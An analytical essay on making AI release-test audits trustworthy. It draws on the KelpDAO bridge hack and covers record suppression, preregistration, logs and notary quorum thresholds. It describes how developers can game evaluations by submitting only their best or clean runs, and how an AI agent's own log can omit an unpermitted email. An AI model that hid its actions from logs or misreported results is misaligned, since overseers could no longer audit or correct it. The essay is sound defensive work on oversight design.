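A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and one blockchain can't read another directly. KelpDAO's token, rsETH, moved between blockchains over a bridge, which locks tokens on one blockchain and releases the same number on another. Before releasing any, the bridge needs evidence that someone locked tokens on the first. KelpDAO got this evidence through LayerZero, a messaging system in which outside verifiers read the first ledger and sign a statement for use on the second. Each project decides which verifiers have to sign, and KelpDAO required only one, run by LayerZero Labs, the company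 behind LayerZero.

According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), the verifier read the first ledger through its own servers and an outside provider's. Attackers had corrupted two of the verifier's own servers, and they knocked the outside source offline. The verifier kept running on the two corrupted servers, which showed a transfer of 116,500 rsETH that had never happened. It signed a statement confirming the transfer, and the bridge released tokens worth about $292 million. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security firms that LayerZero Labs hired, attribute the attack to North Korea.

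Nobody had stolen the verifier's keys. The verifier was a committee of several signing servers with separate keys, and a statement needed signatures from a quorum of them. But LayerZero Labs ran all the servers, and they relied on the same corrupted data, so requiring a quorum did not prevent the false attestation.

LayerZero Labs later reviewed five layers of protection and reported which had held. The last column of this table adds the nearest equivalent in the release test.

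| Layer | Result on 18 April | Equivalent in the release test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verifiers that must sign | Failed: there was no second verifier to disagree | How many notaries the regulator requires |
| Wait before an event counts as final | Not bypassed, but useless because the event was invented | The notary waits for the run to finish |
| Custody of the signing keys | Held | The notary guards its key |
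| Protection of the data that reaches the signer | Failed | The channel that carries M's answers to the notary |
| Signature check on the receiving blockchain | Held | The regulator verifies the signature |

A regulator usually performs only the check in the last row and perhaps asks for evidence about the notary's keys. Both of those layers worked on 18 April.

The damage spread to others who relied on the bridge. According to OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security firm, the attackers deposited 89,567 of the tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about $190 million against them. Aave's software also worked correctly. OpenZeppelin notes that reviews of a project's code don't normally cover which verifiers the project relies on or where those verifiers get their data. The firm sells a service that does, but its description of the gap fits what happened.

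The verifier was independent of its client, KelpDAO, which had no control over the verifier, its keys or its view of the ledger. That independence would have stopped KelpDAO from inventing a transfer. It gave no protection when the verifier itself was wrong, because KelpDAO's rule required only that one signature.

### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero wrote in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, that it had consistently recommended several verifiers and that KelpDAO had chosen to use one anyway. LayerZero Labs added in its May report that KelpDAO had earlier required two verifiers, then cut the number to one.

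KelpDAO replied that LayerZero was blaming a customer for a failure in its own infrastructure. According to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, KelpDAO argued that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, and published screenshots in which someone it identified as a LayerZero employee approved the setup. In a memo to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, KelpDAO said the two companies had reviewed the setup in eight meetings over about two and a half years, and LayerZero had never called it a serious risk. KelpDAO also says that the verifier signed two more forged transfers, together worth over $100 million, which failed only because KelpDAO had paused its software. LayerZero Labs reports no other compromised transactions. Both accounts may be accurate if LayerZero Labs doesn't count transfers that KelpDAO blocked.

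KelpDAO also cited public data on the roughly 2,665 applications then active on LayerZero. About 47% required one verifier, 45% required two, and only about 5% required three or more. These figures show that KelpDAO's choice was ordinary, but they don't show what LayerZero told KelpDAO. They also don't show that half the value on LayerZero depended on one verifier, because they count applications and not the money in them.

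LayerZero changed its position within three weeks. According to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026), the company said it had "made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions and hadn't monitored what the verifier was securing. It still held that developers should choose their own settings.

In September 2026 Evercrest Technologies, the company behind KelpDAO, sued LayerZero Labs and its co-founder Bryan Pellegrino in British Columbia. The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero* (2026) reports Evercrest's allegations that LayerZero told it in February 2024 that there was "no problem" with the default setup, directed it in March 2024 to use a single verifier, and had warned another developer about the defaults. Pellegrino calls the claim meritless, and the court has not yet tested any of this. LayerZero Labs says KelpDAO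 dropped its second verifier, but KelpDAO could have done so on LayerZero's own advice.

Evercrest alleges that LayerZero described the worst a compromised verifier could do as failing "to verify a message correctly". A customer could easily take that to mean that a true message might not get through, but on 18 April the verifier approved a false one. A customer of any notary who expects only delays has no reason to pay for a second notary.

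LayerZero Labs' verifier no longer signs for any project that relies on it alone. Before it signs, several data sources with different providers, hosting and locations must agree. The company is writing a second version of its software in another programming language and plans to require both versions to attest to each message. It has also announced higher defaults, with a minimum of three verifiers. The protocol hasn't changed, so a project can still rely on a single verifier if someone other than LayerZero Labs runs it.

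### What carries over to AI audits

The KelpDAO verifier's failure applies directly to AI audits, because nothing about it was specific to money. The verifier signed what its data sources reported, and a notary that reads M's answers from a logging service, a dashboard or a cloud provider's records would do the same. LayerZero Labs acknowledges that its signing service was designed on the assumption that those sources were honest. An AI auditor can ask a notary whether it makes the same assumption about each of its sources, and what it does when it loses one.

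That second question is easier to answer well in AI auditing. A verifier on a bridge is under pressure to keep working when a source fails, because users are waiting for their money. A release test is less urgent. If the notary compares its own log of M's answers with copies kept by an outside cloud provider, and the provider is unreachable, the notary can wait until it is back before signing, though this delays the release. KelpDAO's verifier would not have signed anything false if it had stopped when the outside source went down.

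The attackers in AI auditing would probably be different. Anyone who could forge a message to the bridge could collect the money within the hour, so the bridge attracted thieves from anywhere. A false release test mainly benefits the developer, which often chooses the notary, pays it and provides the machines. The client in the KelpDAO case relied on the false signature and lost, whereas the client in a release test is usually the audited party and gains from one. Collusion and staged data are therefore likely to be bigger problems in AI auditing than these two cases suggest, since outsiders carried out both attacks. Neither case shows how often notaries collude with their clients.

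A blockchain also makes checking easy. Thousands of computers hold a copy of the ledger, so a second verifier with an honest source would have seen that the transfer wasn't there, even if it had checked months later. M's run leaves no public copy, so a second notary has to watch the run as it happens or rely solely on the developer's files.

However, a test can be run again. If M really solves each task half the time, a fresh run of 400 tasks gives about 200 passes, and chance rarely moves the total by more than 20, far too little to reach 350. A regulator that can run the weights whose hash appears in the attestation can therefore expose a false score, whether the notary lied, lost its key, gave way to pressure or watched the wrong model. A rerun can't show when the original run took place, and it doesn't help with events that can't be repeated, such as an agent's payment. Few regulators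 could afford to repeat a large training run.

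## How records go missing: suppression and incomplete evidence

Rerunning a test can expose an inflated score but not a run that the developer left out. Suppose the developer ran M on all 400 tasks ten times before release and submitted only the best results file as R. A regulator who reruns M gets a score near the one in R and has no reason to be suspicious, even though the claim that "file R holds every result" is false.

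The other nine files are true records that never reached the regulator. A true record can disappear because the audited party never submits it, because the notary refuses or delays, or because it is missing from the log's response to a query. Adding notaries helps in only some of these cases.

### Where a record can disappear

If the developer never submits nine of the ten files, no notary or log will have any record of them. Adding notaries doesn't help if they all rely on the developer to submit files, since ten notaries that each sign R have all signed the same best run. An extra notary helps only if it can observe the runs independently of the developer, for example by logging everything that enters and leaves the machine running M. A developer that can redact an assessor's report before publication can similarly withhold records that the assessor has already written.

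A notary can also refuse to sign or delay signing. Suppose an outside testing company sends the notary a file in which M passed only 180 tasks. The notary may be offline or under a court order, or it may stall because the developer is its largest client. A delay can do as much damage as a refusal, because a bad result signed a week after release comes too late to inform a regulator's decision on whether to allow it. More notaries help, since the testing company can take its file to another one. But if the regulator accepts only statements signed by every named notary, each added notary can also block the record.

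The sender also has to notice that a record is missing. A draft interface for SCITT logs stated that an attack that takes a log offline cannot cause a registration to be lost unnoticed, because the sender can check whether a receipt came back. A reviewer pointed out in an April 2026 security review for the IETF that this holds only if the sender keeps track of what it submitted.

Finally, a log may accept the file with 180 passes and then omit it when the regulator requests every record about M. Using several logs helps if the testing company submitted the file to more than one and the regulator queries more than one.

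### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The unsubmitted record is the hardest of these problems, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of why. Zhao first requires a claim to fix four things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fixes none of these. A claim that every action in some set met a policy then gets one of three verdicts:

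- contradicted, if the records establish that at least one of the actions broke the policy
- supported, if there is evidence that the records captured every action, and each action met the policy
- undecidable otherwise, in which case the auditor names the missing record

In Zhao's example, a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent, using a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The claim is that every such email in March met the policy. Three systems keep records: the agent writes its own log, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

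All three logs agree on one email, so it met the policy. A second email went to a press address. For that email, the agent's log contains only a click on "confirm" in the chat window, and the server's log contains no permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for all of March. For a third email, the agent's log names no permission, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. It is impossible to determine whether the third email met the policy, because a permission may have existed that the surviving records don't show.

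Then the auditor compares the agent's log with the gateway's. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it lists three emails, while the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is undecidable too, and without the gateway's log the auditor would not have known about it.

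The general argument assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Suppose there are two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only that log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

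So if someone could always add a violating action without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help if they cover only the entries the audited party submitted. Leaving out the third email changes none of those entries, so everything still verifies.

These techniques protect the integrity of a record, meaning that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Coverage is a separate property, because an unaltered log can still lack half the events. For example, the hash chains over aider's falsified records verified even where a reply was missing. Financial auditors have long tested for coverage by starting from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and tracing it into the company's books. Even when an event is logged, the entry may have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents*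 (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the result.

Zhao made up the email records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent, so it is unclear how well auditors would apply it. The lemma doesn't depend on such a test, but it does assume that everything the audited party writes down really happened. A developer that also invents results would be harder to audit.

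### Ten runs and one submission

The lemma applies to the release test. In one history, the developer ran M on T once, got 215 passes and submitted the file. In another, it ran the test ten times and submitted only the best result, 215 passes. Either way the regulator holds the same R, the same hashes, the same notary's signature and the same log entry, so it cannot decide whether R holds every result. With twenty notaries, the regulator would hold the same twenty signatures in both histories.

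The size of the deception depends on what the developer selects. Submitting the best of ten runs of M gives about 215 passes instead of 200, a far smaller gain than keeping the best attempt at each task. Selecting whole runs is more serious when the test looks for a single alarming event. If M does something dangerous in 70% of runs, a developer that runs the test ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one clean run, which it can then submit as a genuine record.

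Selection of this kind already happens on public leaderboards. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that compares models head to head, then released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found in a simulation that privately testing 20 variants from a family with an average score of 1,200 raised the top score by about 50 points. An outsider can't tell how much to subtract for this advantage, because it depends on how many variants the developer tried and how similar they were, and both are private.

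The regulator does have one advantage, because contradicting a claim takes far less evidence than supporting it. Suppose a cloud provider's log shows that M ran on T on a day for which R has no results. The regulator has the whole of R, so this one record is enough to contradict the claim, even if other records are missing. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide every discarded run from every independent party.

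### Registering runs in advance

A developer could commit to its runs in advance by entering a plan in a transparency log. The plan would name the model, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. If it lists ten runs and R covers one, anyone can see that R leaves out nine.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes preregistration, already used in medicine and psychology, for studies that treat AI models like participants in a psychology experiment. Before running an experiment, researchers would register the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for retries and every variant they plan to compare. They would then report the results for all the variants. To show how much an unreported choice can matter, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 different ways whether showing a model a number pulls its estimates towards that number. Depending on the setup,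 the estimates moved strongly towards the number, did not move, or moved strongly away from it.

Registration seems to change what people report. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered research found smaller effects and more null results, although people who register may also be more careful in other ways. But a researcher can try many versions first and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore asks for the number of earlier trials and a statement that data collection hasn't begun, though Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie. In the release test, the developer could make ten private runs, register a plan for one, and submit the best file as the registered result. If a notary watches the registered run, the developer can't substitute a file from a private run, but it can still have used the private runs to choose settings that make M look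 good.

Researchers can rule out private trials by registering a test for models that nobody outside the companies can use yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released afterwards. This doesn't work for a developer, which always has access to its own model first. A regulator can get the same protection by reversing the order and having the developer register M's hash before it sees T. The developer then can't have practised on T, although it can run T as often as it likes once it has the questions.

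### Paired records and sequence numbers

A developer can also register each run as it starts. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) describes a similar scheme for AI services that say they refuse harmful requests. The service records each request before deciding what to do, and later records exactly one outcome (refused, generated or failed), so a request without an outcome stands out. In the release test, the developer would log "run 3 started" and then the result of run 3, so it couldn't quietly drop a run after seeing the score.

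The developer could still get around the scheme by removing a run's start and result together, since every remaining pair would match. Kamimura notes that catching this requires a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as a log or a batch with a fixed count. The developer could also record a bad run as a technical failure, which keeps the count balanced, or make a run without recording anything, which Kamimura says the scheme can't detect. The October 2026 revision of the draft drops an earlier statement that recording requests first "prevents" selective logging. The draft has no known outside implementations.

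Sequence numbers would expose a pair missing from the middle. If the notary numbers the runs as they start and R is number 7, six runs came before it. The regulator also has to ask the notary for its latest number, or it won't learn about runs 8 to 10. The developer shouldn't assign the numbers, since it could wait until all ten runs had finished and label the best one run 1.

A record can also vanish before anyone outside has a copy. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for working out which robots or AI agents were responsible for an accident. Each agent signs its messages, and a recorder collects them in time windows. At the end of each window, the recorder publishes a Merkle root that covers every message in it. If someone later deletes a message, its hash is still part of the published record, so an auditor can see that a message is missing and which agent wrote it. The system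 flagged every deletion in 450 simulated tests.

Du and Chen write that their design makes completeness cryptographically checkable, but they assume in a supplementary note that deletions happen only after an epoch closes. They treat a deletion in an open epoch as a compromise of the live recorder, which their proofs don't cover. To limit such deletions, they rely on short epochs and copies of the recorder. If a notary seals its log of M's runs once a day, a corrupt employee has up to a day to remove one. More notaries help if each keeps its own log of what it saw, because the employee would then have to get the run removed from every log before the notaries seal them.

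### A gateway that every run must pass

None of these schemes covers a run that the developer never records. A gateway takes away the choice of whether to record, because every action has to pass through a component that writes the record itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for companies' AI agents and describes the records as "complete by construction", since every decision in the system produces one. As with the gateway receipts described earlier, that is true only of actions that reach the system, and Zhao says that proving no action bypassed every recorded path remains out of reach.

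Du and Chen measured the effect of bypassing the recorded channel. When they moved 31% of the coordination between agents off that channel, 0.157 of responsibility became invisible, on a scale where 1 means that the accident depended entirely on one agent. The system didn't shift that blame to another agent in any of 1,200 simulated cases. An auditor in this position makes no false accusations but may clear an agent that was partly responsible.

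A gateway works well for email because a message has to leave the firm to have any effect, and the firm can send all its mail through one server. A test run has no effect outside the building, and if the developer runs it on a second cluster, no outside system carries the traffic.

However, a notary can act as the gateway if it is the only party that has the test. It would write 400 new tasks, wait until the developer has registered M's hash, and then itself send the tasks to M. Unless the tasks leak, nobody can have run T before, so the notary's log includes the first run. The developer's servers then hold the questions, so the developer can repeat the test privately, but it can't replace the notary's result. This supports only the narrower claim that R holds every result up to the end of the first run. It also requires a new test for every model, and it doesn't show how M did on similar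 tests that the developer wrote.

### Heartbeats

A notary that receives no records for a week can't tell whether M was idle or somebody cut the connection. Figuera describes the same problem for Sello, where an owner who finds an empty log can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that acted elsewhere. Figuera calls this suppression attack the protocol's most fundamental limitation.

Figuera sketches a remedy called a heartbeat but has not built it. Certain services would issue a receipt at fixed intervals whether or not the agent had called them, and a gap in the series would be evidence that someone was suppressing receipts. But the operator can block the heartbeats too and blame the gap on an outage. As a partial fix, Figuera suggests sending some of them directly to the owner. Even an unbroken series would show only that the channel was working. The agent might still have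 used a service that issues no receipts.

Heartbeats are more useful against a silent notary. If the notary publishes a signed statement every hour with the number of the latest run it has recorded, an outage is visible within the hour. To hide run 8, the notary would have to explain a published count of eight or publish a false count that anyone with a copy of run 8 can expose.

### When the log has the record but doesn't return it

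A search can miss records that are in a log. An inclusion proof shows that a given receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt matching a search. Figuera gives the example of a log that holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all of which pass every check. The operator may be withholding the others, or the search index may not include them. Indexing is a concern for Sello because Rekor, the public log it uses, may not support searches on the field that identifies an agent's receipts. The owner may also have searched the wrong log.

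An owner who downloads the whole log and searches it locally can find records that a dishonest operator or a faulty index would leave out of search results. This takes a lot of bandwidth and computation, and the search covers only the copy the operator provides, so the owner still needs witnesses to rule out a split view.

A cheaper safeguard is for the testing company to send its file to several logs. If it uses three, hiding the file takes the cooperation of all three. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy already applies a similar rule to web certificates, requiring those with embedded log promises to have them from at least two distinct log operators. Using several logs protects a record that somebody wants people to see, as websites want with their certificates, but not one that the developer would rather discard.

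*Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026) sets out rules for comparing registries that list AI agents, and they would work just as well for logs of test results. The comparison leaves out any source that fails to respond, because a failed response doesn't show that the record is missing. An omission is suspected when at least one source returns the record and another explicitly reports that it doesn't exist. It counts as found only if the disagreement lasts longer than updates normally take to spread. With fewer than two usable responses, the result is "insufficient" rather than "agree". Chandra warns that the value of using several sources depends on their independence from each other, so three logs that copy from the same feed count as one. The method also can't detect the omission of a record that nobody thought to look up.

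A log's operator can also sign a statement that a search result is complete. Figuera suggests wording such as "these are all the entries that match this search, as of tree size N". The operator could still leave an entry out, but would then be signing a false statement, and a single person who downloads the log can prove it. Transparency-Dev's experimental *Verifiable Index* goes further by building a search index over a log and letting users check both each lookup and that the operator built the index correctly.

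An exhaustive answer covers only the search the regulator made. Changing a single weight gives a model a new hash, so a developer could register ten nearly identical versions of M, test each one, and release the one with the best score. A search for the released model's hash would return one run, and that result could truthfully be certified as complete, even though the developer had tested nine other versions.

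## Requiring t of n notaries: the arithmetic of forgery and blocking

More notaries help a regulator only if the regulator also decides how many must agree. Suppose five notaries each watch M answer the 400 tasks. The regulator could accept R when any one notary signs it, require all five signatures, or choose a number in between. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to get a false record accepted but easier to block a true one.

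Under t-of-n agreement, where t of the n named notaries must sign, the regulator has to fix the list in advance. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) describe CoSi, a protocol in which a group of witnesses cosigns whatever an authority signs. They warn that if anyone could join the group, an attacker could enrol enough fake witnesses to meet the threshold. A developer that could add notaries to the regulator's list could meet the threshold the same way.

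### How many notaries it takes to forge or block

To get a false statement accepted, an attacker needs t corrupt notaries. A notary counts as corrupt here if the attacker can get its signature on the false statement, whether because it colludes, has lost its key, has given way to pressure, or means well but signs without checking. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the regulator will reject a false file that only two corrupt notaries have signed.

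It takes n − t + 1 notaries to block a true statement by withholding their signatures, because that leaves fewer than t to sign. Under 3-of-5, the statement can still be signed if two notaries are offline, but not if three are. The count is the same whether a notary is stalling, is under a court order or has a broken server.

Now suppose the regulator wants a rule that survives any f faulty notaries, which may sign falsehoods or refuse to sign, whichever does more harm. That puts two conditions on t:

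- t ≥ f + 1, so that the faulty notaries can't reach the threshold by themselves
- t ≤ n − f, so that the others can reach it without them

A value of t can satisfy both limits only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. Tolerating one faulty notary therefore takes three notaries and a 2-of-3 rule, and tolerating two takes five and a 3-of-5 rule. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, use the lower limit in a protocol for running copies of one service on several computers. A client accepts a result after f + 1 computers return it, because at least one of them must be working correctly.

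With two notaries, no threshold protects against both forgery and blocking by a single faulty notary. Under 2-of-2, an attacker needs both notaries to forge a statement, but either notary can block a statement alone. A notary could use that power to demand a higher fee the week before release. Under 1-of-2, the developer can bypass a notary that stalls, but one corrupt notary is enough to forge a statement.

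Adding notaries under an "any one of them" rule makes forgery easier, because the attacker can target the weakest. Web certificates have this problem, since a browser trusts hundreds of certificate authorities, directly or indirectly, and any of them can vouch for any website. Syta and colleagues call this "weakest-link" security, and it is why attackers who broke into DigiNotar could issue a working certificate for google.com. If each of a hundred authorities had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In AI auditing, the rule would also let developers choose their notary. If a regulator accepts an attestation from any one of ten approved notaries, the developer can hire the least strict one.

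### When two conflicting statements both pass

A rule can resist forgery and still let through two contradictory statements. Suppose T measures how well M finds security flaws in software, so the developer wants customers to see a high score and the regulator a low one. On Monday it runs the test with little time per task, and M passes 120. On Tuesday it gives M much more time, and M passes 280. The rule is 2-of-3, and notary C is corrupt. The developer shows A the Monday run and B the Tuesday run, and each truthfully signs the file it saw as R. Both results are real, and only C breaks a rule, by signing both. The regulator receives 120 passes signed by A and C, and the customers receive 280 signed by B and C.

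To prevent this, any two groups that can pass a statement must share at least one honest notary, which will refuse to sign a second file as R. Because there are only n notaries, two groups of t share at least 2t − n members. With f faulty notaries, the regulator needs 2t − n ≥ f + 1. To prevent blocking, t must still be at most n − f. Setting t = n − f makes the minimum overlap 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f, and requiring n − 2f ≥ f + 1 gives n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one faulty notary now takes four notaries instead of three, and tolerating two takes seven instead of five.

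| Rule | Corrupt notaries needed to forge | Notaries needed to block | Corrupt notaries needed for a split view | Faulty notaries it survives on all three counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One notary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3-of-4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If t is half of n or less, the developer can get two different files signed without any corrupt notary. Under 2-of-4, A and B can sign one file while C and D sign the other, all in good faith. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) gives the general rule that any two groups of t are certain to overlap only when t is more than half of n.

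These bounds come from research on replicated data, where several computers hold copies and some may misbehave in any way, a failure called a Byzantine fault. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, state that for signed data, n must exceed 3f if any two groups must share an honest member and f faulty members must not be able to block every group. Castro and Liskov explain the bound by counting answers. A client must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f computers, because the other f may never answer. But those f may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers received may be false. The n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f false ones, which requires n > 3f. *QUASI* (2026), a design for group attestations meant to withstand quantum computers, still uses this bound, with 3f + 1 parties of whom at least 2f + 1 must sign.

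The overlap also matters when a regulator asks for records. Suppose the notaries discover that they watched the wrong model and withdraw their attestation. A faulty notary can't alter the signed withdrawal, but it can behave as if it never received it. Malkhi and Reiter give the example of a server that ignores the cancellation of a stolen key. With four notaries, one of them faulty, three can record the withdrawal and the regulator can wait for any three replies. The two groups share at least two notaries, so an honest one will return the withdrawal. With three notaries, only two can be counted on to record the withdrawal or to reply, so the faulty notary may be the only one in both groups.

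All of this assumes that nobody can tell a slow notary from one that has failed. That is realistic for computers that must answer in milliseconds, but a release test can allow days. Each notary could announce the hash it intends to sign and wait a day before signing. In the 2-of-3 example, B would see A's announcement of the Monday file and refuse to sign the Tuesday one, so three notaries would be enough. But an attacker who can cut the connection between A and B for a day can bring back the split view. Castro and Liskov reject safety rules that depend on timing because delaying messages is generally easier than taking over a working computer. The attackers in the KelpDAO case did something similar when they knocked the verifier's outside data source offline.

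### Five notaries with a 5% chance of failure

The counts don't show how likely any of this is. Suppose each of five notaries has a 5% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable. Suppose also that the notaries fail independently, so that one notary's corruption or outage makes another's no more likely. Under 3-of-5, a forgery is possible if three, four or all five notaries are corrupt. There are ten ways to choose three notaries out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

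10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. Blocking also takes three notaries and so has the same probability. The table applies the same calculation to the other rules. Its last column gives the chance that enough notaries are corrupt for a split view.

| Rule | Forgery possible | True statement blocked | Split view possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notary | 5% | 5% | 5% |
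| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.00003% | always |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | always |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 23% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 0.00003% |

Moving from one notary to 3-of-5 makes both forgery and blocking about forty times less likely. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 makes forgery thousands of times less likely still, but nearly one true statement in four is blocked. Under 1-of-5, nearly one false statement in four passes, and blocking is thousands of times less likely than under 3-of-5.

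In the split-view column, 3-of-5 does worse than a single notary. Two groups of three signers may share only one notary, so a developer that can corrupt any one of the five can get two conflicting files accepted. The chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 23%, compared with 5% for a single notary. The harm is more limited under 3-of-5, however. A corrupt notary acting alone can sign two invented files, but if only one of the five is corrupt, each file also needs the signatures of two honest notaries, so the developer has to stage two runs that honest notaries will accept. A regulator worried about split views could require a fourth signature or check that other relying parties received the same file.

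The blocking figures are a little low because they count only outages. A corrupt notary can also refuse to sign, perhaps because a developer's rival paid it to. If every corrupt notary refuses, each notary has a 9.75% chance of withholding its signature, and the chance of blocking rises from 0.12% to about 0.8% under 3-of-5 and from 23% to about 40% under 5-of-5.

The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often notaries of AI tests are corrupt, and the benefit of a panel depends heavily on this figure. If each notary has a 20% chance of being corrupt, a 3-of-5 panel allows forgery about 5.8% of the time, slightly worse than one notary at 5%. At 50%, the panel is no better than one of its members. A regulator that can find one excellent notary shouldn't replace it with five poor ones just to have a panel.

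Independence matters even more, because multiplying 0.05 by itself is valid only if the failures have separate causes. Castro and Liskov assume independent failures and say that, against a deliberate attacker, this requires steps such as giving each computer different software, a different password and a different administrator. The signing servers in the KelpDAO case were not independent, because they all read the same corrupted data. The percentages in the table are too low for notaries that share a supplier, an owner or a view of the run.

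### Choosing the threshold

For most release tests, 4-of-5 is a better choice than 3-of-5. Blocking is about twenty times more likely with 4-of-5, but a blocked statement is visible and the developer can usually wait for an offline notary to return, whereas the regulator may never notice a forged statement. The case for 3-of-5 is stronger for an agent's payment, which has to clear in seconds.

The relying parties can use different thresholds. A CoSi signature records which witnesses were missing, so anyone who receives it can apply their own rule. A customer might accept three signatures on R while the regulator requires four. A rule can also require signatures from different groups, such as at least one notary from outside the developer's country.

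Syta and colleagues also suggest a fallback for when a group refuses to sign. In their example, a phone installs an update automatically only if half the witnesses have signed it, but accepts one with few or no signatures if the owner unlocks the phone and starts the installation. A witness that tries to extort the phone maker can then cause only a small inconvenience. The release test could similarly accept two signatures out of five if the regulator also reruns M itself. Without the rerun, a forger could use this exception with only two corrupt notaries.

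Signing takes almost no work. In tests on a simulated wide-area network, CoSi collected signatures from about 8,000 witnesses in around two seconds. Nearly all the extra work of a larger panel comes from having each notary watch the run, so panels of three to seven are more realistic for AI audits than panels of hundreds.

### One signature for a warning

An approval threshold gives a notary no way to report a problem. Suppose the developer makes an extra run and leaves it out of R, and only notary D sees it. The other four notaries sign R, which passes under 4-of-5, and the regulator may attribute D's missing signature to an outage. D needs a way to sign a dissent, and the regulator needs a separate rule for how many notaries it takes to publish one.

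One signature should be enough to publish a dissent, since a single genuine record of another run contradicts the claim. If a dissent took two signatures, D could never publish one, because no other notary saw the run. Under the one-signature rule, a developer who wants to hide a run that all five notaries saw has to silence all of them. If each notary independently has a 5% chance of staying quiet, the probability that all five do is 0.00003%. If a dissent took three signatures, silencing three notaries would be enough, and the probability of at least three staying quiet is 0.12%.

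Working systems have separated the two thresholds. Chainlink runs a service that, like LayerZero, carries messages between blockchains. According to Chainlink's *CCIP Concepts*, a separate group of computers could vote to "bless" a batch of messages or to "curse", meaning raise an alarm. Each computer had one voting weight for blessing and another for cursing, and the software kept a threshold for each. A computer could also withdraw its vote to curse. Chainlink's *Offchain Architecture* now describes the group's automated role as no longer active, citing user demand, though the emergency safeguard remains. The design is evidence that two thresholds can work in one system, but not that customers will want them.

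Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, sets its threshold for objections at one. After someone posts a claim about the network's state to Ethereum, others can challenge it. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, which describes its dispute system, one honest party is enough to defend the network.

But one corrupt notary, or a thief with one notary's key, could then raise false alarms at any time. In the five-notary example, there is a 23% chance that at least one notary is corrupt. If each dissent automatically stopped a release, every notary would have a veto, and a 3-of-5 rule would be as easy to block as a 5-of-5 rule. A rival company would need to bribe only one notary to delay M indefinitely.

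One notary should be able to publish a dissent without that dissent deciding the outcome. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) takes this approach in a system that decides whether an AI agent has enough evidence to make a risky change, such as switching a company to its backup database. Evidence for a condition and evidence against it must each meet their own standard. One negative report doesn't automatically refute the condition, although whoever writes the policy can give a trusted source a veto. If there is valid evidence on both sides and neither has priority, the system returns "unknown" and doesn't allow the change. It also distinguishes a missing observation from evidence that the condition is false, whereas D's missing signature could mean either. A prototype followed these rules in 2,730 controlled trials on a local machine, but the trials didn't test how well the rules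 would work in an audit.

False alarms do little harm on Arbitrum because Ethereum can check a challenger's proof, so a baseless challenge fails. Many dissents about a release test can also be checked. If D publishes a log of an extra run, the regulator can ask the cloud provider whether that run took place. If a thief uses D's key to announce an invented score, a rerun of M will show that the score is false.

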